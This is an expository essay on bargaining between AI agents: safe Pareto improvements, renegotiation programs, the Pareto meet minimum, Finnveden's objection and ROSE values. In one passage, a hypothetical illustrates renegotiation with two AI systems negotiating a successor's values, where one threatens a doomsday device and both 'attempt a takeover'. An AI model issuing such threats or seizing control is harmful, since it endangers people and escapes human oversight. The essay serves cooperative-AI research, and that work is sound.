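One scheme in the same paper reduces the selection problem to a single number. The players agree to play the outcome with the highest total payoff whatever their tokens show, but each still ends up with the payoff determined by the tokens. Any surplus goes to an outsider who bought the right to it in advance. In one version of the game of Chicken, the outsider receives 24 if both players dare and nothing otherwise. If each player dares with probability 1/6, this right is worth 24/36, or about 0.67. Sauerberg and Oesterheld have the players split the price equally. The players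 could still disagree if each thought it deserved more than half, but the disagreement would at least be explicit, and it would concern only 0.67.

SPIs might help with the dispute over mechanisms. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) extends SPIs to the case where someone decides which game others will play, and suggests using them to compare mechanisms that have several equilibria. If one mechanism were a safe improvement on another for both agents, neither would have a reason to defend the worse one. But this can't settle the choice between van Damme's mechanism and its rivals, because each is better for one agent and worse for the other.

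### Cheaper failure and larger demands

Disagreement can also return when only one SPI is available. An SPI is safe for any given pair of original strategies, but agents may choose different strategies if they know an SPI will be applied. In the two-rule example, the floor of (5, 6.67) changed the agents' strategies because it left both with nothing to lose by holding out.

Suppose an SPI in the Demand Game replaces war with a milder clash in which each country loses 1 instead of 3. If Aliceland thinks Bobbesia will demand the desert with probability 0.4, Aliceland's expected payoffs are as follows.

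| | Aliceland demands | Aliceland refrains |
|---|---|---|
| War costs 3 | 0.4 × (−3) + 0.6 × 2 = 0 | 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 |
| Clash costs 1 | 0.4 × (−1) + 0.6 × 2 = 0.8 | 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 |

Aliceland refrains without the SPI but demands with it. If Bobbesia reasons in the same way from the same belief, the countries go from sharing the desert peacefully, with a payoff of 1 each, to a clash with a payoff of −1 each. The SPI has made both worse off, although it would have hurt neither if they had kept to their original strategies.

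More accurate beliefs wouldn't necessarily help. In the equilibrium where both countries randomise, each demands with probability 1/4 when a clash gives both a payoff of −3, and with probability 1/2 when it gives both −1. The milder clashes are therefore four times as common, and each country's average payoff falls from 0.75 to 0.5.

The false penalty in Alice's instructions is meant to prevent this by making her decide what to demand as though a clash would still lead to war. But Aliceland also chooses its representative, and if it expects Bobbesia to accept an SPI, it can appoint someone more aggressive, knowing that the worst consequences will never happen. A developer could do the same by training an agent to bargain harder.

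A party that foresees this will join an SPI only if joining doesn't encourage the other side to demand more. Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk have proposed two provisional ways to make that condition precise. Participation independence requires an agent to make the same demands whether or not its counterpart joins the SPI. Foreknowledge independence requires it to make the same demands regardless of its prior beliefs about whether the counterpart would join.

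An agent can satisfy the first condition and fail the second. For example, a program might demand 60% of a resource from every counterpart, whether or not the counterpart joins an SPI, so its demand doesn't depend on participation. But if its developer chose 60% because most counterparts were likely to join, and would otherwise have chosen 50%, the demand does depend on foreknowledge. A counterpart that joins then helps reward the higher demand.

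The second condition is also harder to check. A counterpart that can read the program could test participation independence by comparing the program's demands in the two cases. To test foreknowledge independence, the counterpart would need to know what the developer would have done with different expectations, which may not be clear from the code. Evidence that the developer fixed the demand before anyone had proposed an SPI would help.

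With surrogate goals, the order of decisions matters for the same reason. If an agent adopts the surrogate goal before deciding how hard to bargain, it already cares about the threats its demands may provoke, so it has no reason to inflate those demands. If it sets its demands first, it does so knowing that any threats will target something it doesn't yet care about.

Which of the two conditions counterparts would insist on is still an open question. Participation independence may be enough for an agent whose counterpart's demands were settled long ago. An agent facing a newly built counterpart has more reason to ask for foreknowledge independence as well. The two sides may then disagree about what the new counterpart would have demanded if nobody had offered it an SPI.

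## Programs that renegotiate a failed bargain

Two agents may both want an SPI and still fail to adopt the same one. DiGiovanni and colleagues study what happens when each agent writes its program alone, using its own probabilities for what the other will submit. They start with a simple program that renegotiates a failed bargain, then revise it to handle the cases where it fails.

### Naming a single improvement

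A renegotiation program contains a default program, which is whatever the agent would otherwise have submitted, and a renegotiation function. The function takes any outcome of the game and returns one that is at least as good for both agents. For at least one outcome, it must return something strictly better for one of them. The program then works as follows:

1. It checks whether the other program is also a renegotiation program. If not, it runs its default against that program and stops.
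2. It works out the default outcome, which is what the two defaults would do against each other.
3. It applies both agents' renegotiation functions to the default outcome.
4. If both functions return the same improvement, it plays its part in that improvement. Otherwise, it plays its part in the default outcome.

Suppose the defaults in the Scheduling Game are "always slot 1" and "always slot 2", so the agents fail to meet. If both functions turn a missed meeting into a meeting at slot 3, both programs output slot 3 and each agent gets 1 instead of 0. Agents with the same function never do worse than they would with their defaults, whatever those are, so adding the function to both programs is an SPI.

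Renegotiation can improve the outcome without producing a deal. In an example from DiGiovanni, two AI systems negotiate over the values of a successor. A demands a 50% share whatever happens. B demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if A refuses. Versions of A and B that renegotiate make the same demands, but both propose that if these demands conflict, each will attempt a takeover without any doomsday device. They still fight, and neither concedes anything, but they avoid the worst outcome.

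Because any program can serve as the default, an agent can renegotiate without giving up a commitment. In the Demand Game, Aliceland was tempted to order Alice to demand the desert with an army whatever happened. In a program game, it could make that order its default and add a renegotiation function. DiGiovanni suggests that this could answer the objection that earlier SPIs improved on one particular default without a justification for why the parties should start from it.

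Renegotiation programs calculate the default outcome from the code, so agents also don't have to tell each other how they expect the game to go. Sauerberg and Oesterheld point out that players may claim to expect their favourite equilibrium, whatever they really believe, to get a better deal. An agent could still bluff by submitting a tougher default than it otherwise would. But it would also play that default against every program that doesn't renegotiate, so it could lose a deal by bluffing.

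The simple program fails when the two functions return different improvements. Suppose agent 1's function turns a missed meeting into a meeting at slot 1, while agent 2's turns it into a meeting at slot 2. Either meeting would be better than (0,0), but the functions don't match, so both programs play their defaults and both agents get 0.

The same regress arises between programs because, if the defaults clash, choosing between functions that lead to slots 1, 2 and 3 gives exactly the payoffs of the Scheduling Game. Agent 1 should choose the slot 1 function unless it thinks agent 2 is more than three times as likely to choose one of the others. Agent 2 should favour slot 2 for the same reason. With more than two agents, a single function that differs from the rest sends everyone back to their defaults.

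### Announcing a set of acceptable outcomes

An agent has a better chance of a match if it accepts several outcomes. In set-valued renegotiation, each program announces a set of improvements on the default outcome that it would accept. If the sets overlap, a selection function picks an outcome from the overlap that no other outcome there improves on for both agents. If the sets don't overlap, the programs play their defaults. Agents can use shared lotteries, so a set can include payoffs between those of the three meetings.

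DiGiovanni and colleagues consider a case where agent 1 thinks agent 2 will probably accept only slot 2 among the efficient outcomes, but might also accept slot 1. Agent 1 can announce slot 1 together with every outcome that is no better than slot 1 for either agent. Its set then contains every improvement that gives agent 1 at most 3 and agent 2 at most 1.

Suppose agent 2 is demanding and announces the mirror image of this set, whose outcomes give agent 1 at most 1 and agent 2 at most 3. The outcomes in both sets give each agent at most 1, and the best of them is a meeting at slot 3. If agent 2 instead accepts every improvement, the overlap is all of agent 1's set, and they meet at slot 1. Agent 1 gets 1 against the demanding opponent and 3 against the accommodating one. It would have got 0 against the demanding opponent if it had named only slot 1, and 1 against either opponent if it had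 named only slot 3.

The agents can each keep asking for their favourite slot and still avoid a missed meeting, because they also accept some worse outcomes. But each gets only 1, whereas a fair coin toss between slots 1 and 2 would have given each of them 2 on average. The sets of outcomes they accept may also not overlap. If each agent accepts only outcomes that give it at least 2.5, both get 0, because their payoffs never add up to more than 4 and so no outcome is acceptable to both.

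### Sets that depend on the other program

Accepting more outcomes can also leave an agent with a worse deal. In an example from DiGiovanni and colleagues, agent 1 considers adding slot 3 to its fixed set. The addition gets agent 1 a better outcome against one of agent 2's possible sets. Against another, the two agents' sets already overlap on an outcome agent 1 prefers to slot 3, but the selection function picks slot 3 once it is available.

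The coin toss raises the same difficulty. Suppose agent 1 starts with the set described above, which includes slot 1 and everything no better than slot 1 for either agent. Agent 1 thinks agent 2 might insist on at least 2, so it considers adding the coin toss to the set.

| Agent 1's set | Agent 2 insists on at least 2 | Agent 2 accepts any improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Slot 1 and everything no better | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
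| The same, plus the coin toss | 2, 2 | 3, 1 or 2, 2 |
| The same, plus the coin toss only if agent 2 insists | 2, 2 | 3, 1 |

In the middle row, an accommodating agent 2 accepts both slot 1 and the coin toss. Neither is a Pareto improvement on the other, so the selection function may pick either, and agent 1 could lose 1 by offering the coin toss.

In the last row, agent 1 avoids this with a conditional set, which depends on both the default outcome and agent 2's renegotiation function. Agent 1's program reads how agent 2's program chooses its set and offers the coin toss only where it is needed.

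Conditional sets protect an agent that doesn't know what kind of opponent it faces, but they reward the opponent for being demanding. In the last row, agent 2 gets 2 if it insists and only 1 if it accepts any improvement. "Always slot 1" had the same advantage over a program that could read it and give way. If both agents respond by insisting on too much, their sets won't overlap. DiGiovanni and colleagues accept that part of the original bargaining problem returns. They argue that agents will still get at least the Pareto meet minimum, the payoff profile that gives each party the least it gets in any efficient outcome.

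### Whether agents would choose to renegotiate

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under an assumption about beliefs, an agent never expects to do worse by adding a renegotiation function to the program it would otherwise have submitted. This addresses the concern that a willingness to renegotiate might weaken an agent's bargaining position, because an opponent that would have given way to a program that refuses to renegotiate might hold out against one that is willing to.

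The assumption is that nobody punishes renegotiation. When two programs fail to renegotiate, each must respond to the other exactly as it would have responded to the other's default. The agent must be certain of this for every program it thinks the other might submit.

The proof compares the agent's original program with the renegotiating version. If the other program doesn't renegotiate, the new version runs the original program and, by assumption, gets the same response. If the other program renegotiates but returns a different improvement, both play their defaults and the payoffs are again unchanged. If both return the same improvement, the agent does at least as well as before. The new version is therefore at least as good against every program the agent considers possible, so the agent doesn't need to know how likely each one is.

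The table shows what agent 1 gets in the Scheduling Game if it submits "always slot 1", with and without a function that turns missed meetings into meetings at slot 3.

| Agent 2's program | "Always slot 1" | The same, renegotiating to slot 3 |
|---|---|---|
| "Always slot 2" | 0 | 0 |
| "Always slot 2", renegotiating to slot 2 | 0 | 0 |
| "Always slot 2", renegotiating to slot 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Gives way to "always slot 1", even inside a renegotiation program | 3 | 3 |
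| Gives way only to the exact text "always slot 1" | 3 | 0 |

The last row, the conditional program from the original example of a missed meeting, breaks the assumption. Once agent 1 adds a renegotiation function, its code no longer matches, so agent 2's program names slot 2 and the meeting fails. Agent 1 loses 3 even though nobody meant to punish renegotiation. If the last row is possible, adding the function is worthwhile only if agent 1 thinks the third row is more than three times as likely.

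Agent 2 has a good reason to correct this program, because the agent gets 0 instead of 1 when it fails to recognise a stubborn opponent. Deliberate punishment also gives up that payoff, so the assumption is fairly plausible for agents that read each other's code carefully.

However, DiGiovanni notes that agents may have reason not to respond to every detail. An opponent can exploit a program that does, as "always slot 1" exploits the conditional program. An agent might therefore base its demands on something cruder, such as whether an opponent uses SPIs at all, and bargain harder against one that does.

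The result also assumes that agents commit simultaneously and can verify how each other's programs would have responded to different programs. DiGiovanni reports unpublished work suggesting that the core argument doesn't need simultaneous commitment, but says this needs more careful checking.

Even if the assumption holds, the result doesn't guarantee an improvement, because the proof works for any renegotiation function. Agent 1 could add one that leads to slot 1 while agent 2 adds one that leads to slot 2, and they would still end up at (0,0). An agent that expects no match expects neither to gain nor to lose by renegotiating. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that agents break such ties in favour of renegotiating, since this gives them more chances to coordinate.

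The proof also assumes that each agent's beliefs are fixed, but agents may demand more once they expect failure to be less harmful, as they can with other SPIs. If both agents come to expect that any missed meeting will become a meeting at slot 3, agent 2 no longer loses anything by holding out against "always slot 1". If it holds out, a stubborn agent 1 gets a payoff of 1 instead of the 3 it would have got before. Each agent still does best to renegotiate given what it expects, but agent 1 would be better off if neither could.

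According to DiGiovanni, renegotiation programs in this setting automatically satisfy participation independence. But owners who chose tougher defaults because they expected renegotiation would still violate foreknowledge independence.

### Choosing the selection function

Agents that announce sets still need to share a selection function, and this looks like another thing to bargain over. Suppose each agent either accepts both slot 1 and slot 2 or insists on its favourite. One selection function picks agent 1's favourite from the overlap, and another picks agent 2's.

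| Sets announced | Function picks agent 1's favourite | Function picks agent 2's favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents accept both slots | 3, 1 | 1, 3 |
| Only agent 1 insists | 3, 1 | 3, 1 |
| Only agent 2 insists | 1, 3 | 1, 3 |
| Both insist | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The functions give different results only in the top row, where the overlap contains both slots. The agents can still get the same result under either function by removing slots from their sets, which is why DiGiovanni and colleagues don't count the choice of function as a bargaining problem. Suppose both agents accept both slots and planned to use the function that picks agent 2's favourite, slot 2. If they have to use the other function instead, each can announce only slot 2, so that the overlap contains just that slot and the result is the same.

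The same method works for any pair of functions and any sets that overlap. If the old sets didn't overlap, the agents can leave them unchanged, and the defaults run under either function.

This proves that the agents could reach the same outcomes under either function, but not that they would expect to. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that they would. This assumption seems plausible for agents that adjust to the function as easily as they adjust to anything else in the game, but other beliefs lead to different conclusions.

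For example, agent 1 might expect each agent to insist with probability one half, independently of the other and whichever function they use. It would then expect a payoff of 1.75 from the function that picks its own favourite and 1.25 from the other. Agent 2 would have the opposite preference if it held the same belief. They would then be bargaining again, this time over which function to use, although the difference would be only 0.5 for each agent.

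The agents might also adjust too much. Under the function that picks agent 1's favourite, agent 1 gains nothing by insisting on slot 1. If agent 2 accepts both slots, agent 1 gets slot 1 anyway, and if agent 2 insists on slot 2, agent 1 gets 0 by insisting instead of the 1 it would get by accepting both. An agent 2 that works this out will expect agent 1 to accept both slots, so it will insist on slot 2 and get 3. Each agent should then ask for the function that seems to favour the other. This reasoning depends on the agents having only two fixed sets to choose from, and conditional sets would complicate it, but it shows that agents who reason carefully about each other can still care which function they use.

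DiGiovanni and colleagues also describe a way to agree on a selection function. Each agent submits a program for every possible function. At the same time, any one of the agents names a function, and the others then name theirs in turn. If they all name the same function, the programs written for it run; otherwise, the defaults run.

Indifferent agents would accept the first function named, and agents with a preference might too. With the probabilities above, agent 2 expects 1.25 even from the function that picks agent 1's favourite, but gets 0 if two stubborn defaults run. It would still prefer to name the function itself, so the agents could argue about who goes first.

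Even indifferent agents face a pure coordination problem if nobody names a function first. Two developers who never consult each other might choose different functions. If both agents then accept both slots, one program could go to slot 1 and the other to slot 2, even though neither owner objected to the other's function. The mismatch would do no harm if the overlap had a single best outcome, like the meeting at slot 3 in the earlier example, and the programs still recognised each other as willing to renegotiate.

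DiGiovanni and colleagues place one further requirement on the selection function for their later results. If the agents add outcomes that are at least as good for both of them as the function's original choice, its new choice must also be at least as good for both. Picking agent 1's favourite meets this requirement, and so does picking agent 2's, so it doesn't settle which function developers should use. But developers who are indifferent between functions could publish one as a standard long before their agents have a dispute.

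## The minimum payoff that agents can secure without agreeing further

Two renegotiation programs fall back on their stubborn defaults if the sets of outcomes they accept don't overlap. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that each agent has a reason to add particular outcomes to its set, and that if both agents do this, the sets will overlap. Each agent then gets at least its payoff in the Pareto meet minimum (PMM), the payoff profile giving each party the least it gets in any efficient outcome. If E is the set of efficient outcomes,

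PMM = (lowest u₁ in E, lowest u₂ in E)

With two agents, the efficient outcome that one likes least is the one the other likes best, so an agent's PMM payoff is what it would get by giving in completely.

### What the minimum is worth

| Game | If bargaining fails | PMM | An efficient compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling Game | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Two-rule example | 0, 0 | 5, 0 | 5.83, 8.33 |
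| A pie of 100, with costly conflict | −50, −50 | 0, 0 | 50, 50 |

In the Scheduling Game, each agent's worst efficient outcome is a meeting at the other's favourite slot, which gives it a payoff of 1. Both get 1 if they meet at slot 3, so the guaranteed payoff is halfway between the payoff from a missed meeting and the expected payoff from the fair coin toss.

In the two-rule example, the guarantee favors agent 1. The efficient outcomes run from (5, 10) to (10, 0), so agent 1 still gets 5 if it surrenders completely, while agent 2 would get 0, no more than if they failed to agree. This matches the earlier minimum when agent 1 could add a rule of its own choosing.

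The third game comes from *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2024), which explains the result for a wider audience. Two countries can split a territory worth 100 any way they like, but if they fail to agree, they fight a war that leaves each with −50. A country that gives up the whole territory gets 0, so the PMM is (0, 0). The guarantee rules out war, but the countries could satisfy it by leaving the territory to nobody. That would raise their combined payoff from −100 to 0 but waste the 100 that the territory is worth.

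This guarantee may be enough when the alternative is terrible. Macé and colleagues give the example of mutually assured destruction. If both sides would rather give in to any demand than be annihilated, the guarantee prevents annihilation.

In other games the guarantee doesn't help. In the Demand Game, a country with an army can invade one without, which gives the invader 5 and the other country −5. This outcome is efficient because no other outcome gives the invader 5. Each country's worst efficient payoff is therefore −5. War gives each country −3, so guaranteeing the PMM doesn't protect either of them from war. If the countries could first rule out invasions of an unarmed neighbour, the PMM would rise to (0, 0), but they would have to reach that partial agreement on their own.

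### Which outcomes an agent adds

The outcomes that an agent adds make up its Pareto meet projection (PMP). Suppose the programs would otherwise reach outcome a. Agent 1's PMP of a contains every outcome x for which

u₁(x) ≥ max(PMM₁, u₁(a)) and u₂(x) = max(PMM₂, u₂(a))

Each agent gets at least the payoff it would have got anyway or its PMM payoff, whichever is higher. Agent 1 may get more than this, but Agent 2 does not.

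Suppose the agents in the Scheduling Game would otherwise miss each other. Agent 1 then adds every point on the line from slot 3, at (1, 1), to slot 1, at (3, 1), and agent 2 adds every point on the line from slot 3 to slot 2. The two lines meet only at slot 3. If the agents would instead have met at slot 1 half the time and missed each other otherwise, for average payoffs of (1.5, 0.5), the lines they add meet at (1.5, 1). This raises agent 2's payoff from 0.5 to its minimum of 1, while agent 1 keeps its 1.5. Each projection depends on what would otherwise have happened, so an agent needs the conditional sets described earlier to add it.

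An agent that added less might not secure the minimum. If agent 1 added only slot 1 and agent 2 only slot 2, they would again fail to agree. Strictly, each agent needs to add only the outcome in its PMP that is worst for itself, because the projections meet there. But every other outcome in its PMP is better for it and no better for its counterpart, so it has no reason to refuse those.

An agent that added more outcomes would give its counterpart a reason to hold out. Suppose agent 1 also accepts the coin toss, which gives each agent a payoff of 2. Before, every outcome in agent 1's projection gave agent 2 a payoff of exactly 1, so agent 2 lost nothing by accepting slot 1. Now agent 2 can refuse slot 1 and get a payoff of 2 from the coin toss, which cuts agent 1's payoff from 3 to 2.

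This makes the PMP a more cautious offer than Oesterheld and Conitzer's compliant instruction, because an agent that adds its PMP can keep asking for its favourite outcome and concedes only what is needed to secure the minimum.

### The theorem and its proof

The formal result, Theorem 3 in the paper by DiGiovanni and colleagues, depends on four assumptions.

1. The agents can reach a continuous range of payoffs, for example through shared lotteries, so that every projection contains at least one outcome.
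2. They share a selection function that is transitive, which is the requirement mentioned earlier: adding outcomes at least as good for both as its old choice never leaves either agent worse off.
3. Each agent is certain that nobody punishes renegotiation, as in the earlier result about simple renegotiation programs.
4. Each agent is certain that nobody punishes the PMP. If agent 1 adds its PMP, agent 2's set stays the same or grows by outcomes from that same PMP.

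If some agent gets less than its PMM payoff in any subjective equilibrium, and every agent then adds its PMP to its program, the new programs also form a subjective equilibrium with the same beliefs. They give each agent at least its PMM payoff. This result holds for any number of players.

A selection function can fail the second assumption even if it looks fair. Suppose the function picks the efficient outcome with the most equal payoffs and breaks ties in agent 1's favour. The overlap contains (1.5, 1) and (1, 1.5), so the function picks the first. Agent 1 then adds its PMP, and agent 2 accepts slot 1 from it, which pays (3, 1). Slot 1 is better for agent 1 than (1.5, 1) and no worse for agent 2, so (1.5, 1) is no longer efficient within the overlap. The function now picks (1, 1.5) because it is more equal than (3, 1), so agent 1 loses 0.5 by accepting more outcomes. A function that picks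 the highest total payoff avoids this problem, because slot 1 has a higher total than either original outcome.

The proof begins by treating a program that never renegotiates as a renegotiation program with an empty set, which the third assumption allows. It then fixes one program that agent 1 thinks agent 2 might submit and asks what changes when agent 1 adds its PMP. There are three possibilities:

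- Agent 2 accepts none of the added outcomes. The overlap stays the same, and so does the result.
- Agent 2 accepts some of them, and the sets did not overlap before. The programs now choose one of the added outcomes, all of which are at least as good for both agents as the old result.
- Agent 2 accepts some of them, and the sets already overlapped. The additions are at least as good for both as the old choice, so by transitivity the new choice is too.

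Agent 1 does no worse in any of these cases, and the same reasoning applies to agent 2.

Together, the two additions guarantee each agent at least its PMM payoff. Suppose both agents have added their projections, but the programs end at a result, b, that leaves one agent below its PMM payoff. Each agent's set contains its own PMP of b, and the two projections meet at the outcome where each agent gets the larger of its payoff in b and its PMM payoff. Both sets therefore contain an outcome better than b, and the programs would have moved to it, which contradicts their ending at b.

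The argument shows that an agent loses nothing by adding its PMP, but not that it expects to gain. A similar argument would show that an agent loses nothing by adding only its favourite outcome, and two agents that did this could still fail to agree. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore also assume that an agent that expects the same payoff either way will choose the larger set.

The same reasoning can't guarantee the agents more than the minimum. In the territory example, suppose Aliceland is almost certain that if talks fail, Bobbesia will agree to let it have everything. Aliceland's best plan is then to ask for everything and refuse any fallback that gives it less and that Bobbesia would prefer. If Bobbesia believes the same about Aliceland, they can end up with no more than (0, 0), and extra rounds of renegotiation may not help much.

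### Earlier results on talk before play

The idea of the PMM comes from Matthew Rabin's *A Model of Pre-game Communication* (1994), which studies players who talk before they move. Rabin found that players are sure of at least their PMM payoffs in a bargaining problem if they know each other's strategies exactly, apart from any randomising, but not if their beliefs about each other may be wrong. In *Alternating-announcements cheap talk* (2000), Vasco Santos obtained similar results for players who take turns making non-binding announcements that don't directly affect their payoffs.

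DiGiovanni and colleagues point out that subjective equilibrium is closer to the second of Rabin's settings, which has no guarantee. Their theorem restores the guarantee without assuming that players know each other's strategies. This matters because the agents in the Scheduling Game failed by misjudging each other's submissions. A procedure that Yudkowsky proposed in 2013 also secures the PMM when both sides use it, but he did not prove that each side would choose to.

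The theorem still requires each agent to be certain how the other would react to one particular addition. Agents that only talk could hardly be certain of that, since an agent can promise not to react and then react anyway. Programs have better grounds for certainty because each can read how the other chooses its set. But the agents choose their programs before they see each other's code, so they need grounds for certainty at that stage too.

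### Finnveden's objection

The original case for the fourth assumption was that agent 2 has no reason to punish agent 1 for adding its PMP. Macé and colleagues argue that, if agent 2's set is fixed, the addition introduces no outcome that is better for agent 2 and worse for agent 1 than the one they would otherwise have reached. Lukas Finnveden, who also contributed to the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda, found a weakness. Agent 2's set isn't fixed, and agent 1 offers the minimum to any program that renegotiates, however demanding that program's set is, so agent 2 has less to lose by being demanding.

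The Scheduling Game illustrates this. Suppose agent 2 can use either a moderate set, which leads to the coin toss, or a hard set, which contains only improvements that give agent 1 a payoff of at most 1. Agent 1 might respond to the hard set by accepting slot 2 or by refusing. The table lists agent 1's payoff first, then agent 2's.

| Agent 2's set | Agent 1 gives in | Agent 1 refuses, without its PMP | Agent 1 refuses, with its PMP |
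|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Hard | 1, 3 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Let q be the probability that agent 1 would give in to the hard set. Agent 2 gets a payoff of 2 from the moderate set. If agent 1 hasn't added its PMP, agent 2 expects 3q from the hard set, which is better than the moderate set when q is above two thirds. If agent 1 has added its PMP, agent 2 expects 1 + 2q from the hard set, and the threshold falls to one half.

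If agent 2 thinks q is 0.6, it should write a program that uses the moderate set against opponents without the PMP and the hard set against opponents with it. Its expected payoff against an opponent with the PMP is then 2.2 instead of 2. Agent 1 gets 1 instead of 2, whether it gives in or refuses, so it would have done better to leave its PMP out. The fourth assumption rules out this punishment, but agent 2 gains by it here.

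The example requires agent 2 to think that agent 1 may well give in, but to be unable to tell in advance whether it will. A program that could tell would use the hard set only against opponents that give in, and the PMP would make no difference. An agent that had added its PMP would also have less reason to give in, since it gets 1 either way. If agent 2 expected it always to refuse, agent 2 would expect only 1 from the hard set and would go back to the moderate one. So the objection shows that agents could sometimes have good reason to punish the addition, though not that they usually would. This is enough to undermine an assumption that requires certainty.

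DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé acknowledge the problem in a note on their post. The post originally called the assumptions about beliefs mild, but a July 2026 revision calls them arguably strong. In the 2026 agenda, DiGiovanni accepts that the researchers should rework the program because its unconditional fallback encourages exploitation.

### The proposed repair

Agent 1 can fix this by making its offer conditional, adding its PMP only if agent 2 doesn't respond by bargaining harder. In the example, if agent 2 switched to the hard set because of the PMP, it would no longer receive the fallback. It would expect 3q, or 1.8, from the hard set and 2 from the moderate one, so it would have no reason to switch. Agent 1 could then reasonably expect not to be punished.

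DiGiovanni thinks this change appears straightforward but still has to confirm that it makes sense formally. The note on the post is more guarded. It describes the repair as promising but expresses little confidence that it works. One difficulty may be that each program's offer would depend on how the other responds to it. If both made conditional offers, a formal version would have to ensure that neither waited forever for the other's answer.

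Even a successful repair would leave a way to exploit the offer. A program that uses the hard set against everyone isn't reacting to the PMP, so it would still qualify for the fallback. Suppose agent 2 again thinks q is 0.6, and expects a fraction f of its opponents to offer the fallback. A program that is always hard earns 1.8 + 0.4f on average, which beats the moderate program's 2 if f is above one half. Agent 2 could then demand more because it expects most opponents to offer the fallback, and no opponent could detect this by comparing how agent 2's program treats it with and without the PMP. Agent 2's demands would violate foreknowledge independence, although the agents would still get at least their PMM payoffs.

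The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page lists no corrected version of the paper among its 2026 publications. It does list a newer post on three reasons an agent might opt out of an SPI: the SPI could give others an incentive to demand more, opting in or out could signal how aggressive the agent is, and the parties might prefer different SPIs. The post discusses when agents can overcome each obstacle.

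### Relying on the guarantee in the meantime

The guarantee still follows from the four assumptions despite Finnveden's objection. An agent can rely on it against a counterpart it knows won't react to the PMP, such as a program whose set is the same for every opponent. Otherwise, the agent has to weigh the benefit of a fallback against the risk of encouraging a harder line. In the Scheduling Game example, the PMP raises agent 1's payoff from 0 to 1 if agent 2 would have been hard anyway and agent 1 refuses. It lowers agent 1's payoff from 2 to 1 if agent 2 becomes hard because of it. Agent 1 should therefore add its PMP if it thinks the first case is more likely than the second.

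A worse conflict makes the fallback more valuable. Suppose war over the territory would leave each country with −1,000 instead of −50, and that they would otherwise have split the territory evenly. The fallback would save Aliceland 1,000 if the two were going to clash anyway, but Aliceland would lose 50 if the fallback provoked Bobbesia into demanding everything. Aliceland should offer it if the first case is more than one twentieth as likely as the second.

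But the fallback is also more likely to provoke Bobbesia into demanding everything when war is worse. Without the fallback, Bobbesia would have to be about 95% confident that Aliceland would give in before it demanded everything instead of accepting half. With the fallback, 50% confidence would be enough. The one-twentieth threshold alone therefore doesn't determine whether Aliceland should make the offer.

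### What else the guarantee requires

Every agent must be able to verify that the others' programs will run as written. Macé and colleagues assume that this is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. As with simple renegotiation programs, an agent must also be able to check how a program would have responded to a different opponent. DiGiovanni plans to study whether a surrogate goal could make this check unnecessary. A counterpart might then need to verify only that the agent has the surrogate goal and makes its own bargaining decisions.

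The agents must also know each other's payoffs. To calculate its PMP, Aliceland has to find outcomes that leave Bobbesia exactly as well off as its worst efficient outcome would. If Aliceland underestimates how much Bobbesia values some consolation, it could mistakenly offer more than the minimum and give Bobbesia a reason to hold out. Macé and colleagues believe it would be straightforward to extend the result to private information by using commitments that disclose the information only under certain conditions. These commitments would help only if the agents could prove their payoffs to each other.

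The theorem also assumes that the agents submit their programs simultaneously. DiGiovanni and colleagues note that if one agent moves first, its decision to use a renegotiation program could reveal private information to the other. An agent that moves second could also choose its default after learning that a fallback is available. Macé and colleagues describe unpublished work on this case. In it, each agent satisfies participation independence and renegotiates only with agents that do the same. They argue that agents would have an incentive to follow this policy, but only under stronger assumptions about beliefs.

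Finally, the proof requires that an agent not treat its own choice as evidence about the other's. Two copies of the same model, for example, might reason that whatever one decides, the other has probably decided too. The proof compares a program with and without a PMP against the same possible opponents, with the same probabilities. If agent 1 thinks that adding its PMP makes it more likely that agent 2 has chosen a hard set, this comparison no longer shows whether adding it is better, even if agent 2's program would never react to the addition. The evidence could also favour adding the PMP, if agent 1 thinks that doing so makes agent 2 more likely to have added its own. Macé and colleagues avoid the question by assuming that each agent either considers such evidence negligible or ignores it when choosing a program, but copies of one model might well do neither.

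## Whether repeated rounds make the disagreement shrink

In the territory example, two countries that secure the Pareto meet minimum (PMM) avoid a war but may leave land worth 100 unassigned. They could treat that result as a new disagreement point and bargain again, then repeat this with whatever is left. If every round settled a good part of the dispute, the regress would be nearly harmless, because the countries would soon have almost nothing left to argue over.

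### Several ROSE points in one game

In 2022, the pseudonymous writer Diffractor made the case that repeated rounds shrink the disagreement, while looking for a bargaining solution that gives players less reason to threaten each other. Diffractor's solution was the ROSE (random-order surplus extraction) value. One player moves first and takes as much as it can, leaving the other just enough to go along. The second player then gets any further gain available from full cooperation. Each player's ROSE value is its average payoff over the two orders of play.

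This calculation needs a currency in which the players can pay each other. A bargaining problem may not have one, so Diffractor uses an imaginary currency, with weights w₁ and w₂ that convert each party's payoff into it. The weights must match the rate at which the parties can trade payoffs along the Pareto frontier. If a₁ and a₂ are again the parties' best possible payoffs, an efficient outcome x is a ROSE point if

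w₁ × (a₁ − x₁) = w₂ × (a₂ − x₂)

Each party then falls short of its best payoff by the same amount of currency. The exchange rate can change along the frontier, so several points may pass this test.

Suppose two agents can reach any non-negative payoffs on or below the line segments from (0, 10) to (8, 8) and from (8, 8) to (10, 0). Each agent gets 0 if they fail to agree and at most 10 if they agree. This game has three ROSE points.

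| ROSE point | Agent 1's shortfall | Agent 2's shortfall | Exchange rate at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 8.75) | 5 | 1.25 | 1 unit of agent 2's payoff is worth 4 of agent 1's |
| (8, 8) | 2 | 2 | 1 unit is worth 1 |
| (8.75, 5) | 1.25 | 5 | 1 unit of agent 1's payoff is worth 4 of agent 2's |

Agent 1 prefers the last point and agent 2 prefers the first, so agents that both accept the ROSE value can still end up in a dispute.

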